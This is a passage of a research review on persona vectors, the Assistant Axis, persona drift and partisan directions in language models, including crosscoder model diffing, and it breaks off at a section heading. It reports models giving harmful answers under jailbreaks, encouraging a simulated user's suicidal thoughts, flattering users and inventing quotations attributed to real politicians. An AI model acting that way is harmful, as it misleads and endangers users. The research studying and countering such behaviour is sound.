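The team also used the base-model vectors to steer Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers weakened the effect of only the impoliteness vector, probably because the examples were polite. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell during preference training, and the final stage of reinforcement learning made little further difference. In the larger Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference for harmless options also jumped during preference training.

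The three post-trained versions are fairly easy to compare because they all received the same vectors and used the same chat format. Comparisons with the base model are harder to interpret because the format changed too. The evil vector seemed to work better after training on example answers than before it, and the switch to chat format is a more likely reason than the one Moskvoretskii and colleagues give. They attribute the improvement to vectors being easier to extract from chat models, which can't explain it here because all of these vectors came from the base model. The switch in format also complicated Bladon and Bent's comparison of base and chat models.

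A repeat of the experiment on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, partly supports these findings. Vectors already worked at its first public checkpoint, 210 billion tokens (1.4%) into pretraining. This fits an early origin, but the checkpoint is too late to confirm the 0.22% figure. Early vectors for most traits also steered the chat version, but evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it. This may be partly because the team steered the chat version less strongly for evil (c = 0.3) than for sycophancy (0.5) or impoliteness (0.7).

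Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume". This understates post-training, because how strongly a persona is expressed is most of what a user notices. All of these results measure how far steering moves the model, not how it behaves without steering. A chat model can keep a direction that steers it toward evil and still never act that way when it isn't steered.

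### The Assistant Axis

Developers try to suppress evil and impoliteness. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the default persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge removed the out-of-character answers, and the team averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each role.

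They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component had bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on it were very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end of this component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

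For their experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

The two versions point in broadly the same direction, with a similarity above 0.71 in each model's middle layer.

The main axis depends partly on which roles the researchers chose. Claude Sonnet 4 helped draw up the list, which contains many fantastical characters, and a list of 275 professions might have produced a different axis. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. The main axis again had assistant-like traits such as "methodical" and "calm" at one end and traits such as "flippant" and "bitter" at the other. On ordinary chat answers, the persona components accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variance in activations, and much of the rest probably reflects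 subject matter and grammar.

Steering along the axis changed how the models described themselves. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis existed before post-training by taking it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant made helpful human types, such as therapists, consultants and coaches, more common in the continuations, and people with a religious or spiritual purpose less common. Self-descriptions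 such as "friendly" and "kind" also became more common.

A base model has no assistant persona to bring out, so this is good evidence that the axis builds on a contrast between helpful professionals and other kinds of people that predates assistant training. The association with being an AI seems to be added later. Lu and colleagues also report that the main axes of persona variation were nearly identical in Gemma's base and chat versions, but this is less convincing because both versions processed the same answers, all written by the chat model. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the texts.

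### Drift during long conversations

A model doesn't always stay at the assistant end of the axis during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of the three chat models. The chat models stayed close to the default assistant when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one of these conversations, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

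Most of the drift seems to be a response to the user's latest message rather than a gradual slide. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in where the model's next answer lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous answer. If the conversation returns to debugging, the model may well return to its usual persona.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 3 4B that separate the detached assistant from a model absorbed in a role or story. When users expressed strong emotions, these features sometimes became active even though nobody had asked the model to play a role, and the answers turned theatrical. Gemma switched into this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns.

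A model can leave its default persona without becoming harmful. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons were more harmful. A lot about the character that replaces the Assistant therefore can't be inferred from distance alone.

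### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a theory that would explain many of these findings. To predict text well, a base model has to predict what different speakers would say, so in pretraining it learns to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then "elicits and refines" one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely determine how the chat model behaves. They credit several earlier writers with the idea.

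The theory predicts that fine-tuning on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question. A person who slips security holes into code without being asked is probably careless or malicious. According to the theory, this is why training a model on insecure code can make it malicious in general. If the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, the broad malice doesn't appear, although the answers are practically the same. This is the theory's best evidence, because a theory based only on the answers would predict the same result in both cases. The theory would also fit the way GPT-4.1's slant spread from economics to other subjects in Graham and colleagues' experiment.

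Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. Representations that post-training reuses from pretraining may also be the easiest for researchers to recognise, which would make the theory look better supported than it is. Some of their defences also make the theory hard to refute. For example, when a model outputs that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they suggest it is trying to play a knowledgeable character but lacks the ability. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any odd behaviour. The supporting evidence isn't fully independent, since Lindsey is also an author of *Persona Vectors* and *The Assistant Axis*.

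The phrase "elicits and refines" also leaves open the most important question for political slant, which is whether post-training selects a character that already has the slant or adds the slant to a character that lacked it. Under the theory, Qwen's preference for China could have come from Alibaba's post-training in either way.

### Changing the characters in the pretraining text

The Olmo study observed a single training run without changing it, while Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) altered the pretraining text in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. For about a tenth of the documents, another language model wrote a short first-person comment that judged the content by a written set of values. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, another on the same comments only in the last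 phase, and others on none of them. All the models then went through the same post-training.

The model that saw the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the models that saw them late or not at all ranked learning and creativity highest. On moral dilemmas that the comments hadn't covered, early comments improved the model's choices by 19 percentage points more than late ones. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, this advantage was only about four points. Late comments were enough, however, to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks.

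This is much stronger evidence about cause than the tracing of vectors, because the team changed only the timing and kept the comments and post-training the same. It still doesn't show that ordinary assistants get their values this way. The team put a special marker before every comment and later before the assistant's answers. Ordinary web text has nothing like this to indicate which of a model's many characters will become the assistant. The benefits also shrank when the example answers in post-training didn't express the same persona.

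### Can a requested trait explain default behaviour?

Researchers usually extract a persona vector by prompting the model to show the trait. A vector extracted this way shows that the model can represent the trait, but not that the vector affects the model's behavior without such a prompt. For example, researchers could extract a vector for praising Ruritania from a model that never praises it unprompted. Steering with that vector would probably make the model praise Ruritania, but the vector would not explain the model's usual answers.

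Zeng (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, sorted 53 traits in two open models. Some traits appeared by default, including all nine related to carrying out tasks. Others appeared only after steering, and the standard extraction method failed on a third group. Evil was in that third group, but a vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked. So a trait that can be extracted may not be part of the default persona, and a model may still have a direction for a trait when extraction fails.

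The character a model plays when researchers ask it to may also be a special case. Danilov and colleagues had Gemma play a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and separately had it write stories. In the middle layer they examined, the played roles shared 44 of the selected features with the default assistant, while the stories shared seven. An evil persona extracted from a chat model may therefore resemble an assistant acting evil more than a villain in a novel.

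*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that prompting and steering do different things inside a model. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B the same personalities by a system prompt, by a prompt with example dialogues and by steering. The two kinds of prompt produced similar activations, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, while the similarity between steering and prompting was only 0.11 to 0.20. Part of this gap arises because the prompt with examples also contained the description used in the system prompt, which made the two prompts more alike. But 0.11 to 0.20 is still low, which means that steering doesn't simply reproduce the activations that prompting produces.

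*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports something similar for empathy. Telling models to speak as particular kinds of people changed how empathetic their answers were, but three directions for different aspects of empathy captured only 2.6 to 3.1% of the resulting shift in activations. A low share is expected because a model speaking as an engineer also changes its vocabulary and subject matter. A comparison with steering gives stronger evidence that some persona prompts worked largely through something other than these directions. In Llama and Mistral, steering along a direction changed the empathy scores and the activations' position along it together, whereas these prompts changed the scores a lot but moved the activations much less along it.

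A direction that detects a personality trait well can still be poor at producing it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find directions that matched the scores. The directions separated adjectives for opposite personalities well. Steering with them shifted the model's choices from introverted to extraverted statements when it had to pick the five that suited it best from a list of ten, but the effect was hard to see in free text.

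Frising and Balcells added the push only at the last token of the prompt, while the standard method adds it at every token the model writes. The weak effect on free text may therefore partly reflect a weak intervention. They also inspected that text by eye instead of scoring it. Questionnaire scores seem easier to shift. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) shifted eight questionnaire scores in three models, with gaps of 10 to 53 points out of 100 between the lowest and highest scores under steering. This doesn't establish that the models would write differently in a conversation.

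### The case for persona vectors

The best reply to the objection comes from cases where nobody asked for the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found that training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation could all strengthen or weaken the same persona vectors. A model that becomes more sycophantic after fine-tuning has not been told to flatter. If its activations have moved along a vector that researchers extracted by asking for flattery, the vector reflects something that training changed.

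This is compatible with the low similarity that Li and colleagues measured. Suppose a prompt moves an activation 2 units along the sycophancy vector and 10 units in other directions related to tone and topic. The similarity between the whole shift and the vector is about 0.2, even if those 2 units produce all the flattery. The empathy finding is harder to explain this way, because the scores changed without a matching movement along the empathy vector.

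Lu and colleagues provide a test that comes closer to the cause of unwanted behaviour. Their method, activation capping, leaves the model alone until its activation falls below a threshold τ on the Assistant Axis, then moves it back up to the threshold:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length one, and h·v is the activation's position along it. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2 to bring the position up to 5.

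Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told Qwen and Llama to play harmful characters. It cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of other abilities. This suggests that leaving the Assistant's part of the axis helps cause harmful answers, since preventing a mere side effect of the jailbreaks shouldn't have helped much. A push towards the Assistant might suppress harmful answers whatever their cause, but capping only pushed the models up to about the default assistant's average position. About 40% of the harmful answers remained, so the models can also give harmful answers without leaving that part of the axis.

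Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that personas affect more than style. They cite a direction in a model's activations that indicates how much the model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model plays an evil character, the direction becomes strongly active for phishing. The persona seems to change what the model represents as desirable. This result comes from reading activations, so it shows that persona and preference change together, but not which causes the other.

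None of this settles how an ordinary default trait arises. Capping restores the default persona after something has disturbed it, but the objection concerns an undisturbed model. The missing experiment would remove only the sycophancy direction from a chat model that flatters users without any persona prompt. If the flattery stopped and unrelated answers stayed the same, that direction would be part of the cause. If the flattery continued, the model must have another way of producing it. The three different directions for evil in Olmo 3 suggest that this is possible.

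## The partisan direction in Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

Political position can be steered in much the same way as malice or flattery. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had three chat models of about 7 billion parameters begin a statement by each of 552 American politicians. Each layer of these models has many copies of the attention mechanism, called heads, that run in parallel. The researchers fitted a linear probe to each head's output to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate this score from votes in Congress, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). On politicians left out of the fitting, the best probes' predictions correlated with the real scores at about 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the scores between politicians, the correlation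 was about 0.15.

A probe could do well at this if the models had memorised where well-known politicians stand. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without refitting them, to statements in the name of 400 news outlets. The predictions still correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. The researchers then steered the models along the probes' directions while the models wrote essays on nine issues. The harder they steered to the right, the more conservative a judge model rated the essays, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.61. Their prompt started each reply with "I believe that", which left the models little room to avoid taking a position.

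Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass test to seven chat models in 14 languages and steered one of them, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a quarter of its attention heads moved its English answers in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the instructions. Directions taken from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, though the model gave more unusable answers. In Turkish, steering it towards liberal answers raised the number of propositions without a usable answer from fewer than one to about 33 of the 62.

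These experiments used only chat models, so they don't show what post-training does to a partisan direction. Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with its base model.

### A direction learned from tweets

An earlier study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), examined only the chat model. Tam recorded the model's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a probe at every layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. She measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes' AUC started at about 0.53, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and rose only slightly after that. At layer 18, where Tam later steered the model, it was 0.935 on tweets the probe had not been trained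 on.

The parties' average scores are 1.94 standard deviations apart, but when asked directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam interprets this gap as evidence that the model uses partisan information in its tone and framing without reporting it. Part of the gap exists because the two figures measure different things. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of the tweets correctly. That is still well above 64.4%, but we can't tell from a probe what the model does with the information.

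A high probe score can also be meaningless. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on 48 prompts, each represented by 4,096 numbers, and the probes separated the prompts perfectly even when the labels were random. Tam's probe avoids this problem because she used far more tweets than there are dimensions and tested the probe on tweets it hadn't seen. Her steering experiments are more open to doubt because she didn't compare the partisan direction with random ones, as Frank did for a related direction.

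Tam steered the chat model on 150 prompts by adding a vector along the partisan direction, 15 to 30% as long as the model's activation. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model called the policy "more equitable and effective" when she steered it left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when she steered it right. It also made up quotations and attributed them to real politicians from the side it was steered toward. Its advice on which car to buy didn't change noticeably.

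Some of the pushes had the wrong effect. The leftward push on enlarging the Supreme Court produced a quotation, attributed to Barack Obama, that called the idea a "grave threat", while the rightward push produced an argument that a larger court would be constitutional. Both pushes produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. This may be because the direction mixes party with other things, such as style or hostility to whoever is in power. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that studies using a single political axis can confuse several concepts.

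### The same 84 prompts in both models

For the comparison, Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is". She calculated a partisan score for each from the activation h at layer 18:

s = h · ω

Here ω is the list of weights that the probe learned from the chat model. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

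| Score over 84 prompts | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Span | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The two models also wrote differently. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative foundation's own voice, and wrote about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". It called Medicare for All a disaster for the American people and Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. The chat model described both organisations in the third person and, on contested issues, listed arguments or gave a neutral summary. On steak, a non-political topic, both models gave ordinary advice.

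The span slightly exaggerates the difference between the models because it depends on the two most extreme prompts. The Heritage Foundation prompt has the highest base score, 1.253. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would fall to about 0.20, which is still nearly three times the chat model's, so that prompt alone doesn't explain why the chat model's scores are more compressed.

The political meaning of this result is less clear. The average Republican tweet scored 0.080 and the average Democratic tweet −0.086, so the chat model's balanced answers started from activations that scored as more Republican than the average Republican tweet. Scores on these prompts evidently don't mean the same thing as scores on tweets. Tam also cautions against reading the base model's scores as partisan positions, because she trained the probe on the chat model.

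The prompt format might explain some of the compression. The chat model continued the unfinished sentences in the earlier study, but in the later one it often started a new reply, such as "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". This suggests that Tam had put the prompts inside a chat template. If she also took the activation from the last token, as she did for the tweets, that token would be the same template marker for every prompt, while in the base model it would be a word such as "promotes" or "was". Identical tokens should produce more similar activations, regardless of how post-training changed the model's politics.

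### Five silent policy features

Tam next looked for the parts of the direction that carry political content, using a sparse autoencoder she had trained on the activations for the tweets. The autoencoder had 32,768 features but could use only 64 at a time. Among the features that mattered most for telling the parties apart, five had a recognisable political theme. Feature 9036, for example, was most active on attacks on the Biden administration, and all 30 of its top tweets were on the Republican side. Its closest Democratic counterpart was feature 19268, whose theme was progressive advocacy on subjects such as voting rights.

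These five features were occasionally active on the 84 prompts in the base model, but never in the chat model. Tam emphasises that their activation was zero, "not attenuated", and considers this a sign that post-training has removed policy content from the process that produces the answers.

That reading has at least two problems. First, the autoencoder keeps the 64 most active features and sets the rest to exactly zero, so a feature that post-training had only weakened could drop out of the top 64 and look silent. Second, the features aren't silent in the chat model in general, because Tam originally found them in that model's activations while it was processing tweets.

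The third problem is that these features were almost as inactive in the base model. Tam describes activity in seven of 420 possible cases (five features on 84 prompts). Feature 9036 was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt. Feature 12677, which she links to social justice, was active on three political prompts and on three others, about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Neither was active when the base model called Medicare for All a disaster. If the base model can write partisan text while these features are inactive, their inactivity in the chat model doesn't explain why the chat model's text is neutral.

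The chat model also used fewer features overall, 244 across all the prompts compared with 706 in the base model. This could be a real effect of post-training, but one would also expect it if every activation came from the same template marker.

### Where the score of 0.169 comes from

A mean score on the Republican side seems odd for a model that gives balanced answers, and odder still given the many studies in which chat models lean left. (Tam attributes the left lean in those studies to forced-choice tests, though Rozado's free-text measures found one too.) The autoencoder makes it possible to split the score into a constant, the contributions of the active features and an error ε:

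h · ω = b · ω + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · ω) + ε · ω

| Part of the chat model's mean score | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (b · ω) | 0.114 | 68% |
| Active features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |
| Total | 0.169 | 100% |

The constant is the same for every prompt, including the one about steak. The autoencoder learned it from congressional tweets, and the constant roughly reflects where the average tweet falls along ω. About two thirds of the apparent Republican lean therefore comes from the tweets Tam used to train the autoencoder.

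On a typical prompt, about 34 features raise the score by a total of 0.232 and about 30 lower it by 0.191, which leaves the features' net 0.041. Tam attributes 79% of that net increase to a single feature, number 32143. Eighteen of the feature's 20 top tweets came from Republicans, but the tweets cover all sorts of subjects and contain numbered points, citations and formal language. A chat model that has learned to write tidy lists would activate this feature without taking any Republican position.

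The explanation is plausible, but the 79% is weak evidence for it. The remainder is so small that any one of several features could account for most of it, or even exceed it. The figures for feature 32143 are also inconsistent. Tam gives its alignment with ω as 0.027, which yields a contribution of about 0.03 at its average activation of 1.2. Her steering results imply an alignment of 0.073, which would yield about 0.09, more than twice the combined contribution of all the features. The 68% doesn't depend on these figures, and it is enough to show that 0.169 shouldn't be taken as a political position.

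### The same push in both models

To test for a causal connection, Tam pushed both models' activations at layer 18 along five features, two about policy and three about style, and along the full probe direction as a control. She used 12 prompts and five strengths (α from −6 to 6), which gave 360 texts per model. The table shows the average change in the partisan score at α = 6.

| Direction | Change in score at α = 6 |
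|---|---|
| Full probe direction | +12.00 |
| Feature 9036, attacks on the Biden administration | +1.46 |
| Feature 25717, style of tweets on energy, taxes and spending | +1.29 |
| Feature 32143, formal and itemised style | +0.44 |
| Feature 9202, institutional voice | −1.16 |
| Feature 19268, progressive advocacy | −1.28 |

When Tam pushed along feature 9036, the base model called the federal government's diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model described what they were designed to do. When she pushed along feature 19268, the base model called them a moral imperative, while the chat model still gave an informative description, with slightly different emphasis. Neither push changed either model's advice on steak.

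The changes in score were identical in the two models, and Tam treats this as a finding. She concludes that the chat model's representations still respond to steering and that only the link from them to the text has gone. But the score changes follow from the formula. If d is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, then

(h + αd) · ω − h · ω = α(d · ω)

The activation h cancels out, so a network with random weights would give the same result. For feature 9036, d · ω is about 0.243, which gives 6 × 0.243, or about 1.46. Tam notes that the changes depend only on this product, so it's hard to see how they could be evidence about what post-training preserved.

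The remaining evidence is the difference in the texts, which is real but thinly documented. Tam presents examples but no rating of all 720 texts, and the examples are less striking when compared with what the base model wrote without steering. It had already called diversity programmes "not only a good idea" but the law, and abortion access "a right, not a privilege". Steering along feature 19268 did not change which side either text took. Of the political examples she shows, only the one with "a joke" is a clear reversal.

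### Disconnected or outweighed

Tam concludes that post-training leaves the model's partisan structure in place while "severing the causal pathway" from that structure to the text. On this view, the chat model is neutral only in its output, and anything that gets around the habits learned in post-training can bring the partisanship back.

There is good evidence for the first half of the conclusion, that the structure survives. The probe works on the chat model's activations, so they still contain partisan information. Directions from the chat model can also make the base model partisan, which suggests that they represent something similar in both models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found the same pattern for toxic language. In that work, preference training left the vectors that promote toxicity in place and taught the model to bypass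 them.

The second half, that the pathway from the partisan direction to the model's text is severed, is much weaker, mainly because of Tam's own earlier study. In that study, pushing the same chat model along the full direction at the same layer produced partisan text. Gurgurov and colleagues also changed this model's political answers by steering its attention heads, although their test used forced-choice questions. If the pathway had been severed, neither intervention should have worked. Tam regards the earlier result as a way around the model's guardrails, but if pushing along the partisan direction makes the text partisan, the two are still connected.

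A simpler explanation is that the connection still exists, but a habit learned in post-training usually outweighs it. The chat model has learned to open with a neutral description or a list of perspectives. A moderate push may be too weak to overcome that habit, while a large one succeeds. The base model doesn't have the habit, so the same moderate push changes its text.

It is hard to say whether the pushes along single features were too weak. The push along feature 9036 moved the score by 1.46, which is only about an eighth as far as the full direction moved it but nearly nine times the 0.166 gap between the average Republican and Democratic tweets. The strengths in the two studies can't be compared directly, because Tam gave the earlier ones as a percentage of the activation's length and the later ones as fixed amounts. The most useful evidence would be the texts that the chat model wrote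 under the full direction in the later study, where the score moved by 12.00, but Tam reports only the scores for that condition.

In Tam's test, the chat model stayed balanced even after a change along the partisan direction nine times the gap between the parties. Its neutrality may therefore be less fragile than she fears when she suggests that a user's remarks could gradually reveal their party, and that even a small partisan signal could then tip the model's answers. Fu and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested adapt to a user's politics, but a slight drift along this direction seems unlikely to be the whole reason.

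### Runs that would decide the matter

The most urgent experiment is to train a probe on the base model's activations for the same tweets. Du and colleagues made this kind of comparison for truth and refusal, using the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A truth direction taken from the base model could flip the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as the chat model's own direction. The refusal direction didn't carry over: adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. If partisanship behaves like truth, post-training has kept the original structure. If it behaves like refusal, the direction that Tam found in the chat model is at least partly new, and the base model's scores along it are weak evidence of how the model represented partisanship before post-training.

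Both models should also get each prompt as plain text and inside a chat template. If the chat model's scores spread out again in plain text, the template marker causes the compression. If the chat model also becomes easy to steer in plain text, post-training has tied neutrality to the chat format, which would explain why Tam's two studies seem to disagree.

The effect of steering strength needs a finer test. Since α = 6 along the full direction moves the score by 12.00, α = 0.73 would move it by 1.46, the same as feature 9036 at full strength. Tam could compare these two interventions in both models, then raise the strength in small steps until the text becomes incoherent, using random directions of equal length as controls. Judges would rate every text for slant and coherence without knowing which model or intervention produced it. If the chat model stayed neutral at every strength that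 still produced coherent text, that would support the claim that post-training had severed the connection. If it turned partisan at, say, three times the strength the base model needs, post-training would only have made the connection harder to use.

A probe learns the direction that best separates the tweets, which may not be the direction that changes the model's text most. Gurgurov and colleagues steered with a simple difference of averages because earlier work had found it more effective than a probe's weights. On Tam's tweets, that simpler direction separated the parties much less well than the probe did (AUC 0.715), but nobody has tested which of the two steers Llama 3.1 better.

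Even a clear result would come from only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and wouldn't show which part of post-training was responsible. Tam credits reinforcement learning from human feedback, but her comparison covers post-training as a whole. Du and colleagues used a version of the same base model that other developers had trained only on example answers. Running Tam's prompts and pushes on that version would show whether training on example answers is enough to make a model keep its neutral tone. Olmo 3's checkpoints would allow the same test at successive stages of one model's training.

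## Features for party-line and patriotic answers in Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama

Tam chose one trait, partisanship, and trained a probe to find it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead compared two chat models to find features that one has and the other lacks. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B they found a feature that makes answers about China follow the Communist Party's line, and in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found one that makes the model boast about the United States. Only the Qwen feature seems to affect the model's normal answers much.

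### One set of features for two models

An ordinary sparse autoencoder breaks up the activations of one model. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, can do this for two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder turns their activations, xᴬ and xᴮ, into a single list of feature strengths, z. Each feature i has two directions, dᵢᴬ for rebuilding model A's activation and dᵢᴮ for rebuilding model B's. Leaving out constants, training minimises

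loss = ‖xᴬ − Σ zᵢdᵢᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − Σ zᵢdᵢᴮ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding the two activations. The third penalizes the use of features so that few are active at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If dᵢᴮ is close to zero, the feature adds almost nothing to the rebuilt activation of model B, and researchers treat it as exclusive to model A.

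Lindsey and colleagues tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the researchers couldn't immediately make sense of most of those.

The loss favours features that both models share because, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a shared feature incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in both models. If a feature reduces the error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3 in each model it serves, an exclusive feature improves the loss by 2 and a shared one by 4. A crosscoder has room for far fewer features than the models seem to contain, so most of the features it learns are shared. An exclusive feature has to be useful very often to be included. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often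 as shared ones, and that many responded to texts with nothing obvious in common.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary by the same two researchers, compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to give a translation for every word. Such a dictionary would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor looking for untranslatable words would miss it.

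### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides the features into three sections before training starts: section A for the first model alone, section B for the second alone, and section S for both. Its loss is

loss = ‖xᴬ − Σ(A and S) zᵢdᵢᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − Σ(B and S) zᵢdᵢᴮ‖² + α · L(aux)

The crosscoder must rebuild each model's activation from that model's own features and the shared ones. The first model's own features (section A) can't reduce the second model's error, so training doesn't push them to become shared. The last term helps revive features that have stopped responding to any text, and a small α (0.03) keeps it from dominating the loss. The crosscoder keeps only the strongest features, an average of 200 per token, and sets the rest to zero instead of using a penalty λ.

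Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two imaginary models. The dedicated version recovered more of those 102 than the standard one, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts, but it also tended to produce more false positives. They accept this because they want a tool for screening, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

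Reserving 5% of the features for each model makes about 6,550 features "exclusive" to Qwen and as many to Llama, regardless of how much the two models differ. Being in a reserved section is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects a real difference between them.

### From 13,000 reserved features to five

To compare Llama with Qwen, the researchers needed pairs of activations for the same text, but the two models divide text into tokens differently. One might treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Their program extended the shorter piece until both covered the same text, then took the activation at the last token of each. This produced 100 million pairs from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. The crosscoder had 131,072 features.

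The 13,000 features were too many to read by hand, so Claude Opus 4.1 screened them first. For each feature, it read the ten texts on which the feature was most active and wrote a short description. It then received this description with the same ten texts and ten random ones, and judged which texts fit. Jiralerspong and Bricken counted a feature as interpretable if at least 80% of these judgments were right. Claude also flagged descriptions that suggested something harmful, such as violence, deception or censorship. The researchers then picked promising features and tested them by steering.

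| Features left after each step | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active on some texts | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Political, with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

The four political features in Qwen were the general party-line feature and three narrower ones, on Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese loans to developing countries.

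The search was only partly open-ended. The crosscoder learned its features without labels, but the researchers already suspected that they would find political ones, because earlier work had shown a DeepSeek model refusing questions that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's summary calls the party-line feature "exactly the kind of 'unknown unknown'" that ordinary tests can miss. The paper itself uses that description only for a feature the researchers hadn't expected, which controls another model's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

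The flagging was also based on harm, which isn't the same as slant. Of Qwen's 251 flagged features, 157 concerned violence, hacking or sexual content. A feature that made a model praise a particular country's food would probably have passed as harmless and gone untested.

Claude's description of the party-line feature refers to human rights issues in China, political dissent, and the persecution of activists and religious groups, but not to the party line. The name comes from what happened when the researchers steered with the feature. The feature may respond to sensitive subjects, and Qwen may have learned to answer in the official manner when it is active. This would fit both the description and the steering result.

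### The exclusivity score

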